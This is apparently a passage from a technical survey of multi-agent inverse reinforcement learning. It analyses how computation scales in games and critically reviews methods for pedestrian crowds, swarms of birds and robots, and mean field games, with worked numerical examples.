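The equations for linear-quadratic games grow quickly with the number of agents, even though solving them doesn't require a search over sets of actions. If each of N agents has d state variables, the joint state has Nd. In a feedback game, each agent has a value matrix that covers every pair of these variables, so the solver stores N matrices of size Nd × Nd, or N³d² numbers. In an open-loop game, each agent has one multiplier (the costate from earlier) for each joint state variable, or N²d in total. The table gives these amounts for a single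 time step with d = 4, such as an agent's position and velocity in a plane.

| | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback value matrices | 128 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Open-loop multipliers | 16 | 100 | 400 | 40,000 |

The open-loop game needs even fewer multipliers if each agent's inputs affect only its own state, as with cars. Each agent takes the others' plans as fixed, so it needs multipliers only for its own motion, which makes 40 for ten agents. According to Jain and colleagues, most work on these games uses open-loop strategies because feedback equilibria take a lot of computation.

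Computing time also grows with the cube of the total number of state and input variables, even in linear-quadratic games, according to earlier results cited by Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025) in *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning*. At that rate, ten agents take 125 times as long as two. Qiu and colleagues note that most existing work on game-theoretic planning uses static scenes or small groups, such as five agents or fewer.

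Measured computing times grow in a similar way. In *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026), the game solver took an average of 28 milliseconds with three agents and 308 with six. The whole planner went from 44 to 1,269 milliseconds, mainly because it also considers different ways for the agents to pass one another. If each pair can pass on the left or the right, three agents have 8 combinations and six have 32,768. The planner took 74 milliseconds with four agents and 232 with five, so a robot that replans ten times a second could use it with four agents but not with five.

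### Partners who keep changing

In adversarial training, all the agents learn at once, so each one trains with others whose policies keep changing. Suppose every agent changes 5 percent of its choices between collecting a batch of data and learning from it. The chance that all the other agents would still act the same way at a given step is 95 percent with one other agent, 63 percent with nine, and less than 1 percent with 99.

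Agents in a larger group can also amplify one another's adjustments. Suppose that each agent's best response is to offset a fifth of the others' combined departure from equilibrium, and that every agent starts 1 unit too high and they all revise at once. With five agents, each ends up 0.8 too low, and the errors die out over further rounds. With seven, each ends up 1.2 too low, and the errors grow. Smaller adjustments would restore stability, but they have to shrink as the group grows, which slows the learning.

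The reward estimates are unstable during training because each discriminator learns from behaviour that depends on every agent's partly trained policy. Haynam and colleagues argue that this instability, along with variance that increases with the number of agents, makes it hard for multi-agent IRL to balance cooperative and competitive goals.

### Which agent caused what

If a pedestrian slows down with one other person nearby, that person is the obvious reason. With nine people nearby, the reason could be any one of them, or any of 36 pairs whose members would have no effect separately, such as a couple blocking the path. The observer needs recordings in which the neighbours' behaviour varies enough to tell these explanations apart.

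A related problem in teams with a shared reward is that each member's effect on the reward becomes harder to measure as the team grows. Suppose each member adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward, and one member can raise the total by 1 by choosing a better action. In a team of two, the other member's contribution has a standard deviation of 1. In a team of ten, the others' combined contribution has a standard deviation of 3, so measuring the effect of the better action takes nine times as much data. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that each agent's knowledge of the whole system becomes less complete as the group grows.

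### Pedestrians at a campus crossing

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025) inferred separate costs for people crossing a busy university intersection. The costs depend on distance to the goal, distance to other people and effort. Their method builds on the maximum entropy algorithm of Mehr and colleagues. It adjusts the weights in one person's cost at a time and solves the game again before each adjustment, so one pass through the group requires one solution per person. If the time for each solution is proportional to the cube of the group size, the time for a pass is proportional to the fourth power of the group size.

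Nobody knows a pedestrian's exact equations of motion, so Chandra and colleagues assume that people keep a constant velocity. They also approximate the costs as quadratic. Each person's choices then follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix depends on the inverse of the cost's curvature. People tend to walk in nearly straight lines, where the approximated cost has almost no curvature. Inverting a curvature close to zero can give very large variances, or even negative ones, which are impossible.

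Their remedy is to add an amount g, computed from the diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ, to every diagonal entry:

$$\tilde\Sigma = \Sigma + g I.$$

Suppose two quantities each have a variance of 1 and their covariance comes out as 1.2. Their difference would then have a variance of 1 + 1 − 2.4 = −0.4, which is impossible. Adding 0.3 to each variance raises this to 0.2. The larger variances make the modelled people more random, although Chandra and colleagues, who call the step a "tractability-rationality trade-off", say it makes them less random. They chose the added amount, g, by rule of thumb and leave open how much it changes the predicted behaviour. It could also distort the inferred weights, since these depend on the assumed noise.

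The main dataset, Speedway, came from a laser scanner at the crossing. After filtering, it contained 20 walks, five from each of four directions. Chandra and colleagues formed every combination of three walks from different directions, which gave 500 three-person interactions. If the people in a combination did not cross at the same time, they could not have reacted to one another. Each walk also appears in 75 combinations, so a random split would put the same walks in both the training and the test data.

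The table shows the average error over a predicted path and the error at its end, both in metres. ETH/UCY is a set of five sparser pedestrian recordings, and its figures are averages over all five. Trajectron++ and Expert-Goals are neural networks that predict paths without inferring costs.

| | Speedway, average | Speedway, end | ETH/UCY, average | ETH/UCY, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent IRL | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 1.17 |
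| Trajectron++ | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Expert-Goals | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Chandra and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The new method has the smallest errors on Speedway, where having few parameters is an advantage because there are only 20 different walks to learn from. The abstract reports a more than twofold improvement over single-agent IRL on this dataset, but the errors are only 35 and 25 percent lower. The improvement is more than twofold on the sparser recordings, where interaction should matter less. Some of that improvement may therefore be unrelated to modelling interaction, since the new method also gives each person separate weights, while the single-agent method uses one cost function for everyone.

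Every game in the Speedway test has three people, and Chandra and colleagues did not test how the method scales to larger groups. If solving time grows with the cube of the group size, a game with 50 people would take about 4,600 times as long to solve as one with three, and a pass through the group would take about 77,000 times as long. They evaluated only the predicted paths because the pedestrians' true cost functions are unknown.

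### Limiting who affects whom

One way to handle larger groups is to assume that each agent interacts with only a few others. Qiu and colleagues train a neural network to select which other agents matter to a given agent, then solve a smaller game that leaves out the rest. With ten agents, there are 512 possible selections of the other nine. To avoid trying them all, the network gives each agent a weight between 0 and 1 during training and turns the weights into yes-or-no choices afterwards.

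In Qiu and colleagues' ten-agent planning test, the game reduced by their network had fewer than three players on average, including the planning agent. If solving time grows with the cube of the number of players, the reduced game takes less than a fortieth of the time to solve. The planning agent's smallest distance to anyone else averaged 0.50 metres, compared with 0.57 when it considered everyone. Selecting everyone within 1.5 metres gave 0.48, within the margin of error of the network's result. On recordings of real pedestrians, all the selection methods had almost the same average error, and Qiu and colleagues report that their network predicted better than the full game. This may be because people respond to only a few neighbours, but the full game could also be a poor model of pedestrians for other reasons.

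These tests mostly concern prediction and planning with known cost weights. When the weights are unknown, leaving out someone who affects the behaviour is a more serious error. If a person swerves to avoid a cyclist whom the model has excluded, the method has to attribute the swerve to another neighbour or to the person's own preferences. A model limited to local interactions also can't represent direct responses to distant events, such as a driver slowing down because of brake lights several cars ahead.

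### Simpler rewards

An observer can keep every agent in the game but restrict how their actions combine to determine rewards. For example, each agent's reward can be a sum of terms that each depend on its own action and one other agent's. With ten agents and five actions each, specifying one agent's reward in one state then takes 225 numbers instead of 9,765,625. This pairwise form can't represent effects that depend on several other agents at once. For instance, two slow cars side by side can block a road even though a driver could overtake either one alone.

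The separable rewards that Freihaut and Ramponi study need only 50 numbers, because each agent's action contributes to the reward independently. But in a one-shot game, an agent with a separable reward has the same best action whatever the others do. The stag hunt's rewards cannot be separable, because hunting stag is better than hunting hare only if the partner hunts stag too. In a Markov game, agents with separable rewards can still affect one another's choices, but only through the state.

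### Treating the others as fixed

The reduction described earlier gives each agent its own single-agent problem, so the number of problems grows only in proportion to the number of agents. However, each inferred reward then depends on how the other agents currently behave. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues also observe that rewards learned naively in this way tend to lack insightful structure.

Solvers for the forward problem can use the same idea while still taking some account of the others' responses. In iterated best response, which Jain and colleagues describe as a common way to find open-loop equilibria, the solver optimises one agent's plan with the others fixed, does the same for each of the other agents in turn, and repeats the cycle. Each step takes little computation, but the process may not converge. In the coin-matching game it never does, because one player always wants to change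 its coin after the other has moved.

### Sharing parameters

Agents can also share one set of parameters while keeping their own positions and choices. A recording of ten pedestrians then provides ten examples for estimating a single reward function, and adding pedestrians does not add unknowns. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) uses sharing in a setting where the rewards are known. It trains one policy for each of two types of building, in 27 minutes total, and uses the same two policies for groups of 7 to 1,000 buildings. The method assumes that no building's actions affect another's state. By comparison, methods that evaluate the joint state and action during training are typically limited to a few dozen agents and need retraining whenever the number changes.

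Symmetry is another way to reuse data. In a task where agents must gather in one place, rotating the whole scene should not change which movements are good. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds symmetry to MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL and tests them with 5 to 20 agents. In one example, an agent was to the right of most of its group. The reward inferred by ordinary MA-AIRL favoured accelerating further right, while the reward inferred by the symmetric version favoured accelerating left, towards the others. However, a method that assumes symmetry cannot represent a real preference for one direction, such as keeping to the right on a footpath.

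Sharing one reward assumes that agents of the same type want the same things. If half the pedestrians are hurrying to a lecture and half are out for a stroll, the shared reward describes an average that may fit neither group. Separate rewards for the two groups would fix this, but the observer would first have to work out which pedestrians belong to each group.

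## Swarms: one reward shared by identical agents

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2017) consider groups such as starling flocks, which can contain thousands of birds. They assume the extreme case of parameter sharing, in which all agents have the same sensors, reward and policy, so the observer has to find only one reward.

### Interchangeable agents

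Their model, the swarMDP, represents a swarm as N copies of one prototype agent. Each copy has a local state, such as its position and heading, but perceives only a local observation o, such as the angle between its heading and the average heading of its neighbours. Its reward R(o) and action π(o) depend only on its current observation, so it has no memory. A transition model for the whole swarm determines how all the agents' actions together change their states.

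The agents have to be interchangeable. If two agents swap local states, their observations must also swap, and the swarm must then evolve as it would have without the swap, except with the two agents exchanged. In a flock, this rules out a bird that sees further than the others, or one that the others recognise and follow.

Each agent collects the reward for its own observation, so sharing a reward function does not make the agents a team. If the function rewards having neighbours on every side, birds in a flock will compete for places in the middle.

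### Why swapping two agents changes nothing

Suppose bird 1 is at the edge of the flock and bird 2 is in the middle. Their prospects differ, but if they trade places and headings they also trade prospects, since nothing else distinguishes them. Let $V^1(s)$ be the discounted reward that bird 1 can expect from swarm state s when every bird follows π, and let σ(s) be the same state with the two birds exchanged. Then

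$$V^1(s) = V^2(\sigma(s)).$$

A bird does not know the swarm state. The value it can attach to an observation is an average over all the states in which it might be making that observation:

$$V^n_t(o) = \sum_s P_t(s \mid o^n = o)\, V^n(s).$$

If the starting arrangement favours no particular bird, s and σ(s) are equally likely at every later time. The averages for birds 1 and 2 then contain the same values with the same probabilities, so they are equal. The same argument applies to any pair of birds, so all N agents have the same local value function.

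The observer has only one reward, one policy and one value function to estimate, as in a single-agent problem, although the other agents still matter through the average. With 36 possible observations and 13 actions, a table of action values has 468 entries, whether the swarm has 200 or 2,000 members.

That average can change over time. Shortly after a random start, a bird's alignment with its neighbours reveals little about the rest of the flock, but later it suggests that the whole flock is aligned. Šošić and colleagues avoid this complication by considering only the behaviour that the swarm settles into. Their proof that the local value settles requires the swarm's state to converge, which never happens in a flock that keeps flying. For a flock, the natural condition would be that the probability distribution over states converges. Under either condition, the method is not designed for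 passing events, such as a flock's reaction to a hawk.

### The learning loop

Many single-agent IRL algorithms repeat three steps: find a good policy for the current reward, measure how that policy behaves, and adjust the reward. Only the first two steps need to change for a swarm.

For the third, Šošić and colleagues use an existing method that looks for the reward under which the recorded swarm beats every policy learned so far by the widest margin. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the observation, and the weights solve

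$$\max_{\lVert w \rVert \le 1} \; \min_j \; w^\top(\mu_E - \mu_j).$$

Here $\mu_E$ contains the discounted feature totals of the recorded swarm, averaged over its members, and $\mu_j$ contains those of the j-th learned policy. The histories of 200 agents provide less information than 200 independent samples because neighbours influence each other, although this dependence weakens with distance.

Finding a policy is harder, since changing it changes the behaviour of every agent's neighbours too. Šošić and colleagues look for a policy that is a best response to a swarm in which everyone else already follows it. (Mean field models carry this idea to infinitely many agents.) Their algorithm, heterogeneous Q-learning, keeps one table of action values for the whole swarm and divides the agents into two groups. Greedy agents take the action with the highest value in the table, and exploring agents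 act at random. After each step, every agent's experience updates the table:

$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(o,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a')\big),$$

where r is the reward the agent received, o′ is its next observation and α is the learning rate. Half the agents explore at first. The number of explorers and the learning rate then fall to zero over 200 iterations, which also reduces the influence of experience from the disorderly early stages.

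The division into groups lets agents learn how to rejoin a flock they have strayed from. If all agents followed the current policy and each took a random action 5 percent of the time, a given agent would have about a one in three million chance of acting at random for five steps in a row, and its neighbours would also have to stay on course during those steps. When some agents explore for many steps while the others act greedily, agents often stray from a flock that stays on course.

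Šošić and colleagues have no proof that the algorithm converges, though it did in all their simulations. When agents see only part of the state, the policy it converges to may not be the symmetric Nash equilibrium they describe. The algorithm checks only whether an agent would gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the shared policy. Suppose a bird has to turn left twice to reach food, and its surroundings look the same before and after the first turn. A single left turn gains nothing, so a policy of flying straight passes the check, even though turning left whenever the bird sees those surroundings would be better.

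### Flocking particles and flipping spins

The first test used the Vicsek model, a standard physics model of flocking. Two hundred particles moved at constant speed in a square whose opposite edges were joined. At every step, each particle turned to the average heading of all particles within a tenth of the square's width of it, with a random error of about 10 degrees. If the particles were spread evenly, each would have about six neighbours.

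The learning agents observed only their misalignment with their neighbours, divided into 36 bins of 10 degrees, and could turn by up to 60 degrees in either direction. The recovered reward, averaged over 100 runs, was high for alignment and low for misalignment. The particles follow a rule rather than a reward, so there is no true reward to compare it with.

Šošić and colleagues therefore compared the global patterns by the length of the average heading vector. This order parameter is 1 when all particles move in the same direction and close to 0 when their directions are random. Agents trained on the recovered reward came close to the original flock. They did worse when the method estimated the feature totals from a single agent, and worse still with a hand-written reward given only for being in the bin around perfect alignment.

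The order parameter is a meaningful test because the method fits only how much time agents spend at each misalignment. Two separate flocks flying in opposite directions would have the same local misalignments as a single flock, but an order parameter of zero.

The second test used the Ising model of magnetism, with 10,000 atoms on a 100 × 100 grid. Each atom's spin points up or down, and the atom observes how many of its 24 nearest neighbours have the opposite spin. It can only keep its spin or flip it. In the demonstrations, every atom adopted the majority spin around it. As in the first test, agents trained on the recovered reward came close to the demonstrated behaviour, measured here by the total number of disagreements between neighbours.

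The recovered reward was neutral for atoms that disagreed with most of their neighbours. Šošić and colleagues find this reasonable, because an atom surrounded by the opposite spin is in a well-ordered region and needs only one flip to join it. (That works only if the neighbours keep still. In a pattern of stripes two atoms wide, away from the edges, each atom disagrees with 15 of its 24 neighbours, so all of them flip at once and the disagreement remains.)

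### Different goals, the same flock

In the first test, the reward could depend only on misalignment, so the method could not have returned a reward based on anything else. The test therefore doesn't show that the particles' goal is to align.

*Learning to flock through reinforcement* (Durve, Peruani and Celani, 2019) shows how misleading this can be. Its agents also saw only the average heading of their neighbours, but they received a penalty of 1 whenever their number of neighbours fell, and no penalty for misalignment. A learner placed among 200 particles that followed the Vicsek rule lost neighbours in half of all steps at first and in about a tenth after training. By then its policy was identical to theirs. Groups without any Vicsek particles learned the same rule. An observer who applied the swarMDP method to these agents, with misalignment as the only observation, would infer that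 they were rewarded for alignment, when they were only penalised for losing neighbours.

The two motives lead to different behaviour once the agents have other options. In Brambati, Celani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together*, agents move in an unbounded plane and choose how to combine matching their neighbours' heading with steering towards their neighbours' centre. If they are penalised only for large distances, they mostly steer towards one another and form a compact swarm with no common direction. An ordered flock appears when crowding is penalised too. The cost is based on

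$$L(d) = \frac{1}{d} - \frac{2}{\sqrt d},$$

where d is the average distance to an agent's neighbours. L is lowest, at −1, when d = 1. It rises to −0.75 when the neighbours are four times as far away and to 0 when they are four times as close. With this cost, 100 agents reached an order parameter of about 0.95. Groups of up to 1,600 stayed ordered when all agents learned from shared experience, but large groups partly lost cohesion when each agent learned separately.

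An alignment reward would work badly in open space because, as Brambati and colleagues note, groups whose members only align with each other spread apart over time. In the Vicsek test, the joined edges of the square kept the particles close. A fleet of drones given the recovered reward in open space might fly in the same direction but drift out of contact.

When agents can see less, more rewards fit their behaviour. Šošić and colleagues prove that if a reward makes an action best in every possible swarm state, it also makes that action best on average given the agent's observation, but a reward can make an action best on average without making it best in every state. Observing the agents in varied groups would help rule out some of these rewards, as Villin and Dimitrakakis found when separating altruism from agents' own rewards.

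*Inverse reinforcement learning for objective discovery in collective behavior of artificial swimmers* (2025) studies four simulated swimmers trained for a different goal, moving efficiently through a viscous fluid. It infers rewards from their motion, then uses symbolic regression to search for a short, readable formula that fits those rewards. Saving energy could also be a reason wild fish swim together.

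### Pigeons with leaders

Birds in a real flock may not be interchangeable. Two studies infer a separate reward for each pigeon, using GPS recordings in which earlier research had found leaders and followers.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bird Flocking Behavior*, Pinsler, Maag and colleagues (2018) applied the maximum entropy model to nine pigeons on a homing flight. Each bird's reward could depend on closeness to the others, crowding, alignment, its place in the flock and its own effort. They trained the model on 30 seconds of flight (150 time steps) and tested it on the next 30 seconds. Simulated birds with the inferred rewards flew as a flock, and the same rewards also produced sensible behaviour on a free flight. They then looked for leaders by checking which birds had unusually large weights in another bird's reward, but the hierarchy they found was not consistent from one flight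 to the next.

*Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons* (Islam, 2026) assumes the hierarchy instead of inferring it. One of ten pigeons leads, and each of the other nine tracks the bird ahead of it with a delay of 0.2 or 0.6 seconds. A follower's cost is a weighted sum of its squared position error, squared velocity error and squared acceleration along each of three axes. Islam infers the weights with the hard version of Molloy and colleagues' residual method, fixing the weight on vertical acceleration at 1. The table shows the results for one follower, pigeon B, on four free flights.

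| Flight | Position | Velocity (two horizontal axes, vertical) | Horizontal acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF4 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 5.9 | 12.5, 13.1 |
| FF5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.0, 1.9, 3.8 | 5.9, 5.3 |
| FF7 | 0, 0, 0 | 17.9, 10.9, 59.9 | 279.4, 317.4 |
| FF9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 5.2, 4.7 |
| All four together | 0, 0, 0 | 5.3, 3.0, 13.6 | 39.5, 39.5 |

Islam suggests that the birds care more about saving energy and matching velocity than about following an exact path. But the same bird's weights differ by a factor of more than 50 between flights, and Islam acknowledges that the solution is not unique. For every pigeon reported, the data determine some combination of weights at least 100 billion times less well than the best-determined combination. Combining the flights did not help, because they were too similar.

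Measurement error could also produce this pattern. Pinsler and colleagues, who used the same recordings, note that the GPS error is much larger vertically than horizontally. Errors in height look like vertical accelerations, so a bird would seem not to mind accelerating vertically. Its horizontal weights would then look large by comparison. Noise can also push the weight on position towards zero, as in the earlier example of a player who makes a single move.

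An observer who knows which birds lead could keep the swarm model by including each bird's role in its local state and observation. Birds with the same role would then be interchangeable. The same method could separate predators from prey. However, the observer would have fewer examples of each role to learn from, and only one example of a leader if the flock has a single leader.

### Robots built to be identical

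Robot swarms fit the assumption better, since their designers usually give every robot the same hardware and program. *Show me what you want* (2023) infers a reward for such swarms from demonstrations that specify only the robots' final positions. Other recent work learns a shared policy without trying to recover a reward. *CBIL* (Wu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) imitates schools of fish directly from video, with one policy for all the simulated fish, but adds hand-written rewards based on biology to stabilise training.

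*Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026) adapts GAIL to a group of three robots on wheels. The robots share one policy, which receives only the sensor readings of the robot it controls. The discriminator receives 23 features of the whole group, such as its average speed, how spread out it is and how recently it visited each part of the arena, so it could distinguish one flock from two. Each task had five runs, and each run used five 51-second recordings of a person directing simulated robots.

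The learned policies matched the demonstrations at standing still and outscored them at driving at full speed. They outscored them because they imitated imperfectly: the demonstrated robots stopped to turn at walls, while the learners steered around them. When the task was to gather in one place, the learners mostly stood still. The person had gathered the robots quickly, so most of each recording showed them standing still. Policies for five of the six tasks also ran on real robots, where the behaviours were generally still recognisable.

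The method failed at holding a constant moderate speed and at foraging, in which robots carry virtual items between two marked areas. The human demonstrations of foraging usually scored above 150 points, but the learners moved at random and made deliveries only by accident. Kraus and Kuckling suspect that the arena had too few features for the robots to navigate by, and that the discriminator distinguished the learners' behaviour from the demonstrations too easily to help the learners improve. The policy's lack of memory is another likely obstacle. On the plain floor between the two areas, a robot's sensors don't show which area it visited last, so the policy has no basis for choosing the next one.

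## Mean field games: replacing the crowd by its distribution

A driver choosing a route cares how many cars are on each road, not which cars they are. A mean field game therefore models a single agent and replaces the others with their distribution over states, called the mean field, in the limit of infinitely many agents. The swarMDP also treats agents as interchangeable, but it models all N of them.

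### One agent and a distribution

The agent that remains is the representative agent. In state s at time t, it takes an action a, receives the reward $r(s, a, \mu_t)$, and moves to state s′ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a, \mu_t)$. Here $\mu_t(s)$ is the share of the crowd in state s. If everyone follows the same policy π, the crowd moves according to

$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s \mu_t(s) \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, \mu_t).$$

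The resulting sequence of distributions, μ, is the population flow. A mean field equilibrium is a flow μ and a policy π that meet two conditions:

- Best response: π maximises the representative agent's return when the crowd follows μ.
- Consistency: if everyone follows π, the crowd does follow μ.

The first condition treats the crowd's distribution as fixed, because one agent among infinitely many cannot change it. The second requires the distribution the agent assumed to match the crowd's actual distribution.

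The limit greatly reduces computation. Even if a hundred agents are treated as interchangeable, so that only the number in each of ten states matters, there are about 4.3 trillion possible configurations. A population flow needs only ten numbers per time step, however many agents there are. Once the flow is known, finding a best response is a single-agent problem.

Finding an equilibrium can still be difficult. Suppose travellers choose between two routes. Route A always costs 1, and route B costs 2m, where m is the share of travellers using it. In equilibrium half of them use B, and both routes cost 1. The usual algorithm alternates between computing a best response to the current flow and computing the flow that this response produces. If it starts at m = 0.6, everyone switches to A. B then costs nothing, so everyone switches to B, which raises its cost to 2, and the algorithm keeps alternating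 between these extremes. If travellers instead follow the logistic rule with an inverse temperature of 1, the share using B goes from 60 percent to 45, 52 and 49, and settles at 50. In this example, the algorithm is certain to settle only if the inverse temperature is below 2.

### Real crowds are finite

When N travellers each choose B half the time, a traveller on B has an expected cost of 1 + 1/N because they add to the congestion there. A traveller who switched to always taking A would reduce their expected cost by 1/(2N), so the Nash gap of the mean field policy is 0.005 with 100 travellers.

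General guarantees are weaker, because the share of travellers on each route fluctuates. The standard deviation of the share on B is 5 percentage points with 100 travellers and 0.5 with 10,000. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (Cao, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a bound that shrinks at the same rate for cooperative agents with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. With N agents, the average cost per agent under the mean field policy exceeds the lowest possible by at most an amount of order 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the bound. For selfish agents, *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) cites a result that the equilibrium policy is approximately a Nash equilibrium in a large population, but does not give the rate at which the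 approximation improves with population size.

The approximation can fail if costs jump. Let B cost 1 when at most half the travellers use it and 2 otherwise. In the limit, sending half of them to B is an equilibrium. In a finite crowd whose members each choose B independently with probability one half, more than half of them choose B about half the time, however many travellers there are, and the Nash gap stays at about 0.25.

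### A selfish crowd is not a single planner

According to Chen and colleagues, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2018) were the first to try to infer rewards in mean field games, by turning the whole game into one MDP. Its state is the crowd's distribution, its action is the policy that everyone follows for the next step, and its reward is the crowd's average reward. The flow equation determines the next state without randomness. Any single-agent IRL method can then infer the average reward from recordings of the crowd. Chen and colleagues call this population-level inference.

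The optimal policy of this MDP is the one a planner would choose for everyone. It produces the social optimum, the consistent flow and policy with the highest average return. Chen and colleagues point out that the reduction therefore holds only if the agents cooperate fully. Selfish agents ignore how their actions lower others' returns.

To see the effect on inference, let route B cost cm, with c unknown. Selfish travellers settle where cm = 1, so m = 1/c. A planner minimises the average cost,

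$$(1-m) + c\,m^2,$$

and chooses m = 1/(2c). With c = 2, half the selfish travellers use B and the average cost is 1, while the planner would send a quarter of them there and bring the average down to 0.875. (Chen and colleagues describe a social optimum as a particular mean field equilibrium. Here it is not one, because B would cost only 0.5 and everyone on A would want to switch.)

Now suppose an observer sees half the travellers on B and assumes this split is the social optimum. Solving 1/2 = 1/(2c) gives c = 1, half the true value. The observer would conclude that traffic could not be improved, when a toll of 0.5 on B would produce the social optimum.

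Chen and colleagues instead propose individual-level inference, which looks for a reward $r(s, a, \mu)$ under which the representative agent could not do better against the observed crowd. In the example, it correctly infers c = 2. But if the travellers do cooperate, with a quarter of them on B, it would make the opposite mistake and infer c = 4.

Chen and colleagues present individual-level inference as suitable for both kinds of crowd, but the observer has to know which kind it is. A good result on one cooperative game would not show that the method suits both, because the equilibrium and the social optimum sometimes coincide, for example when the cost of each route is proportional to the share of the crowd using it.

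### What a single distribution leaves open

Even an observer who correctly assumes that travellers are selfish cannot tell from the even split how B's cost depends on crowding. Any cost that equals 1 when half the travellers use B explains the split equally well, including 2m and a constant cost of 1.

If roadworks raise the cost of A to 1.5, the true cost function predicts that 75 percent of travellers will use B, while the constant one predicts that all of them will. An observer who saw the new split would learn that B costs 1.5 when 75 percent of travellers use it. The observer therefore needs recordings of crowds with different distributions, just as the observer of a few firms needed rivals with different policies. A recording of a crowd that has settled down contains only one distribution. If the crowd changes over time, a single recording contains many, which helps as long as the reward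 function stays the same.

Some effects of the crowd on rewards cannot be inferred from behaviour, however much the crowd varies. One of Chen and colleagues' test models is a market of firms. A firm earns 0.03 per time step for each level of its own product's quality, pays 0.2 whenever it invests in quality, and loses 0.2 for each level of the market's average quality. No single firm can change the average, so removing that last loss would not change how firms behave. A planner choosing for all the firms would behave very differently from them, because raising every firm's quality by one level earns each firm 0.03 but loses it 0.2 through the higher average.

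### Holding the crowd fixed

Chen and colleagues' method, MFIRL, looks for the reward that solves

$$\max_r \Big[\, J(\mu^E, \pi^E) - \max_\pi J(\mu^E, \pi) \,\Big],$$

where J(μ, π) is the return of an agent that follows π while the crowd follows μ, and E marks the recorded behaviour. The difference is never positive, and it is zero when the recorded policy is a best response to the recorded crowd. Both terms use the recorded crowd, which the observer estimates by counting how many agents are in each state. The observer therefore solves a single-agent problem for each candidate reward and never has to compute an equilibrium.

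Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the true reward parameters solve this problem. Other rewards solve it too, including a reward of zero.

An exact best response can change abruptly when the reward changes slightly, so the algorithm replaces it with a logistic policy whose inverse temperature is 1. This rules out the zero reward in some cases, but it also fixes the scale of the inferred reward. Suppose the recorded agents always take the better of two actions, and let δ be the inferred advantage of that action. Under the inferred reward, they earn $\delta/(1+e^\delta)$ more than agents following the logistic policy. The algorithm maximises this difference, so it returns δ ≈ 1.28 whatever the true advantage is.

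The tests covered five small models with 100 agents and 50 time steps: the investing firms, computers that can be cleaned of malware, a virus outbreak, rock-paper-scissors, and a choice between left and right. The demonstrations came from a social optimum in the virus and left–right models and from an equilibrium in the others. The table shows how far policies trained on the inferred rewards were from those trained on the true rewards after the transition rules had changed, measured by the KL divergence summed over all states and time steps.

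| | Demonstrated play | Population-level | MFIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Equilibrium | 1.13 | 0.31 |
| Malware | Equilibrium | 1.47 | 0.41 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Equilibrium | 7.55 | 7.09 |
| Virus | Social optimum | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| Left–right | Social optimum | 0.73 | 0.68 |

MFIRL did much better on the first two models, but the difference in rock-paper-scissors was smaller than the variation between runs. The differences in return were modest. In the investment model, policies trained on the reward from MFIRL earned −35.5 and those trained on the reward from population-level inference earned −35.9, compared with −35.1 for the true reward.

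For this comparison, Chen and colleagues computed the social optimum under each reward. The score for the investment model therefore depends on the penalty for average quality, which cannot be inferred from equilibrium play. If the learned reward contained this penalty, it came from how the neural network extrapolates.

MFIRL also makes better use of data. One play of a game with 100 agents gives it 100 individual trajectories, but gives population-level inference only one population flow. This helped in a larger test, a battle between two groups of 64 agents on a grid. An agent earned 0.2 for attacking an opponent and 5 for destroying one, and attacks were worth less when its allies were far away. MFIRL came closer to the experts than population-level inference did when agents had individual rewards, and it needed less data when each group shared its average reward. Chen and colleagues report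 these results only in graphs.

### Noisy crowds and adversarial training

MFIRL assumes that agents never make mistakes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, drop this assumption with a method called MF-AIRL. Each agent receives a bonus for randomness and so follows the logistic rule. The distribution of the crowd must be consistent with this noisy behaviour. The resulting equilibrium is the mean field counterpart of a quantal response equilibrium.

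The reward affects the probability of a recorded trajectory in two ways. It determines how an agent responds to the crowd, and it also determines the crowd, for which there is no general formula. MF-AIRL uses the recorded crowd $\hat\mu$ instead and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\Big[\sum_t r_\omega(s_t, a_t, \hat\mu_t)\Big] - \log \hat Z_\omega,$$

where ω stands for the reward parameters and $\hat Z_\omega$ normalises over trajectories. This has the form of the single-agent maximum entropy model. To avoid computing $\hat Z_\omega$, MF-AIRL trains a discriminator of the same form as MA-AIRL's, with the mean field as an additional input. The shaping function can depend on the mean field too.

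Chen and colleagues prove that, as the number of recorded trajectories grows, the simplified objective has a stationary point that maximises the original likelihood. They do not show that training finds this point. The proof also assumes a unique equilibrium. As in the stag hunt, uniqueness is guaranteed only if the noise is large relative to the rewards.

The next table shows policy deviations when the demonstrations were noisy and the transition rules changed after training. Each method learned from 100 trajectories.

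| | Population-level | MFIRL | MF-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 1.06 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Malware | 1.54 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Virus | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 6.47 | 6.56 | 6.11 |
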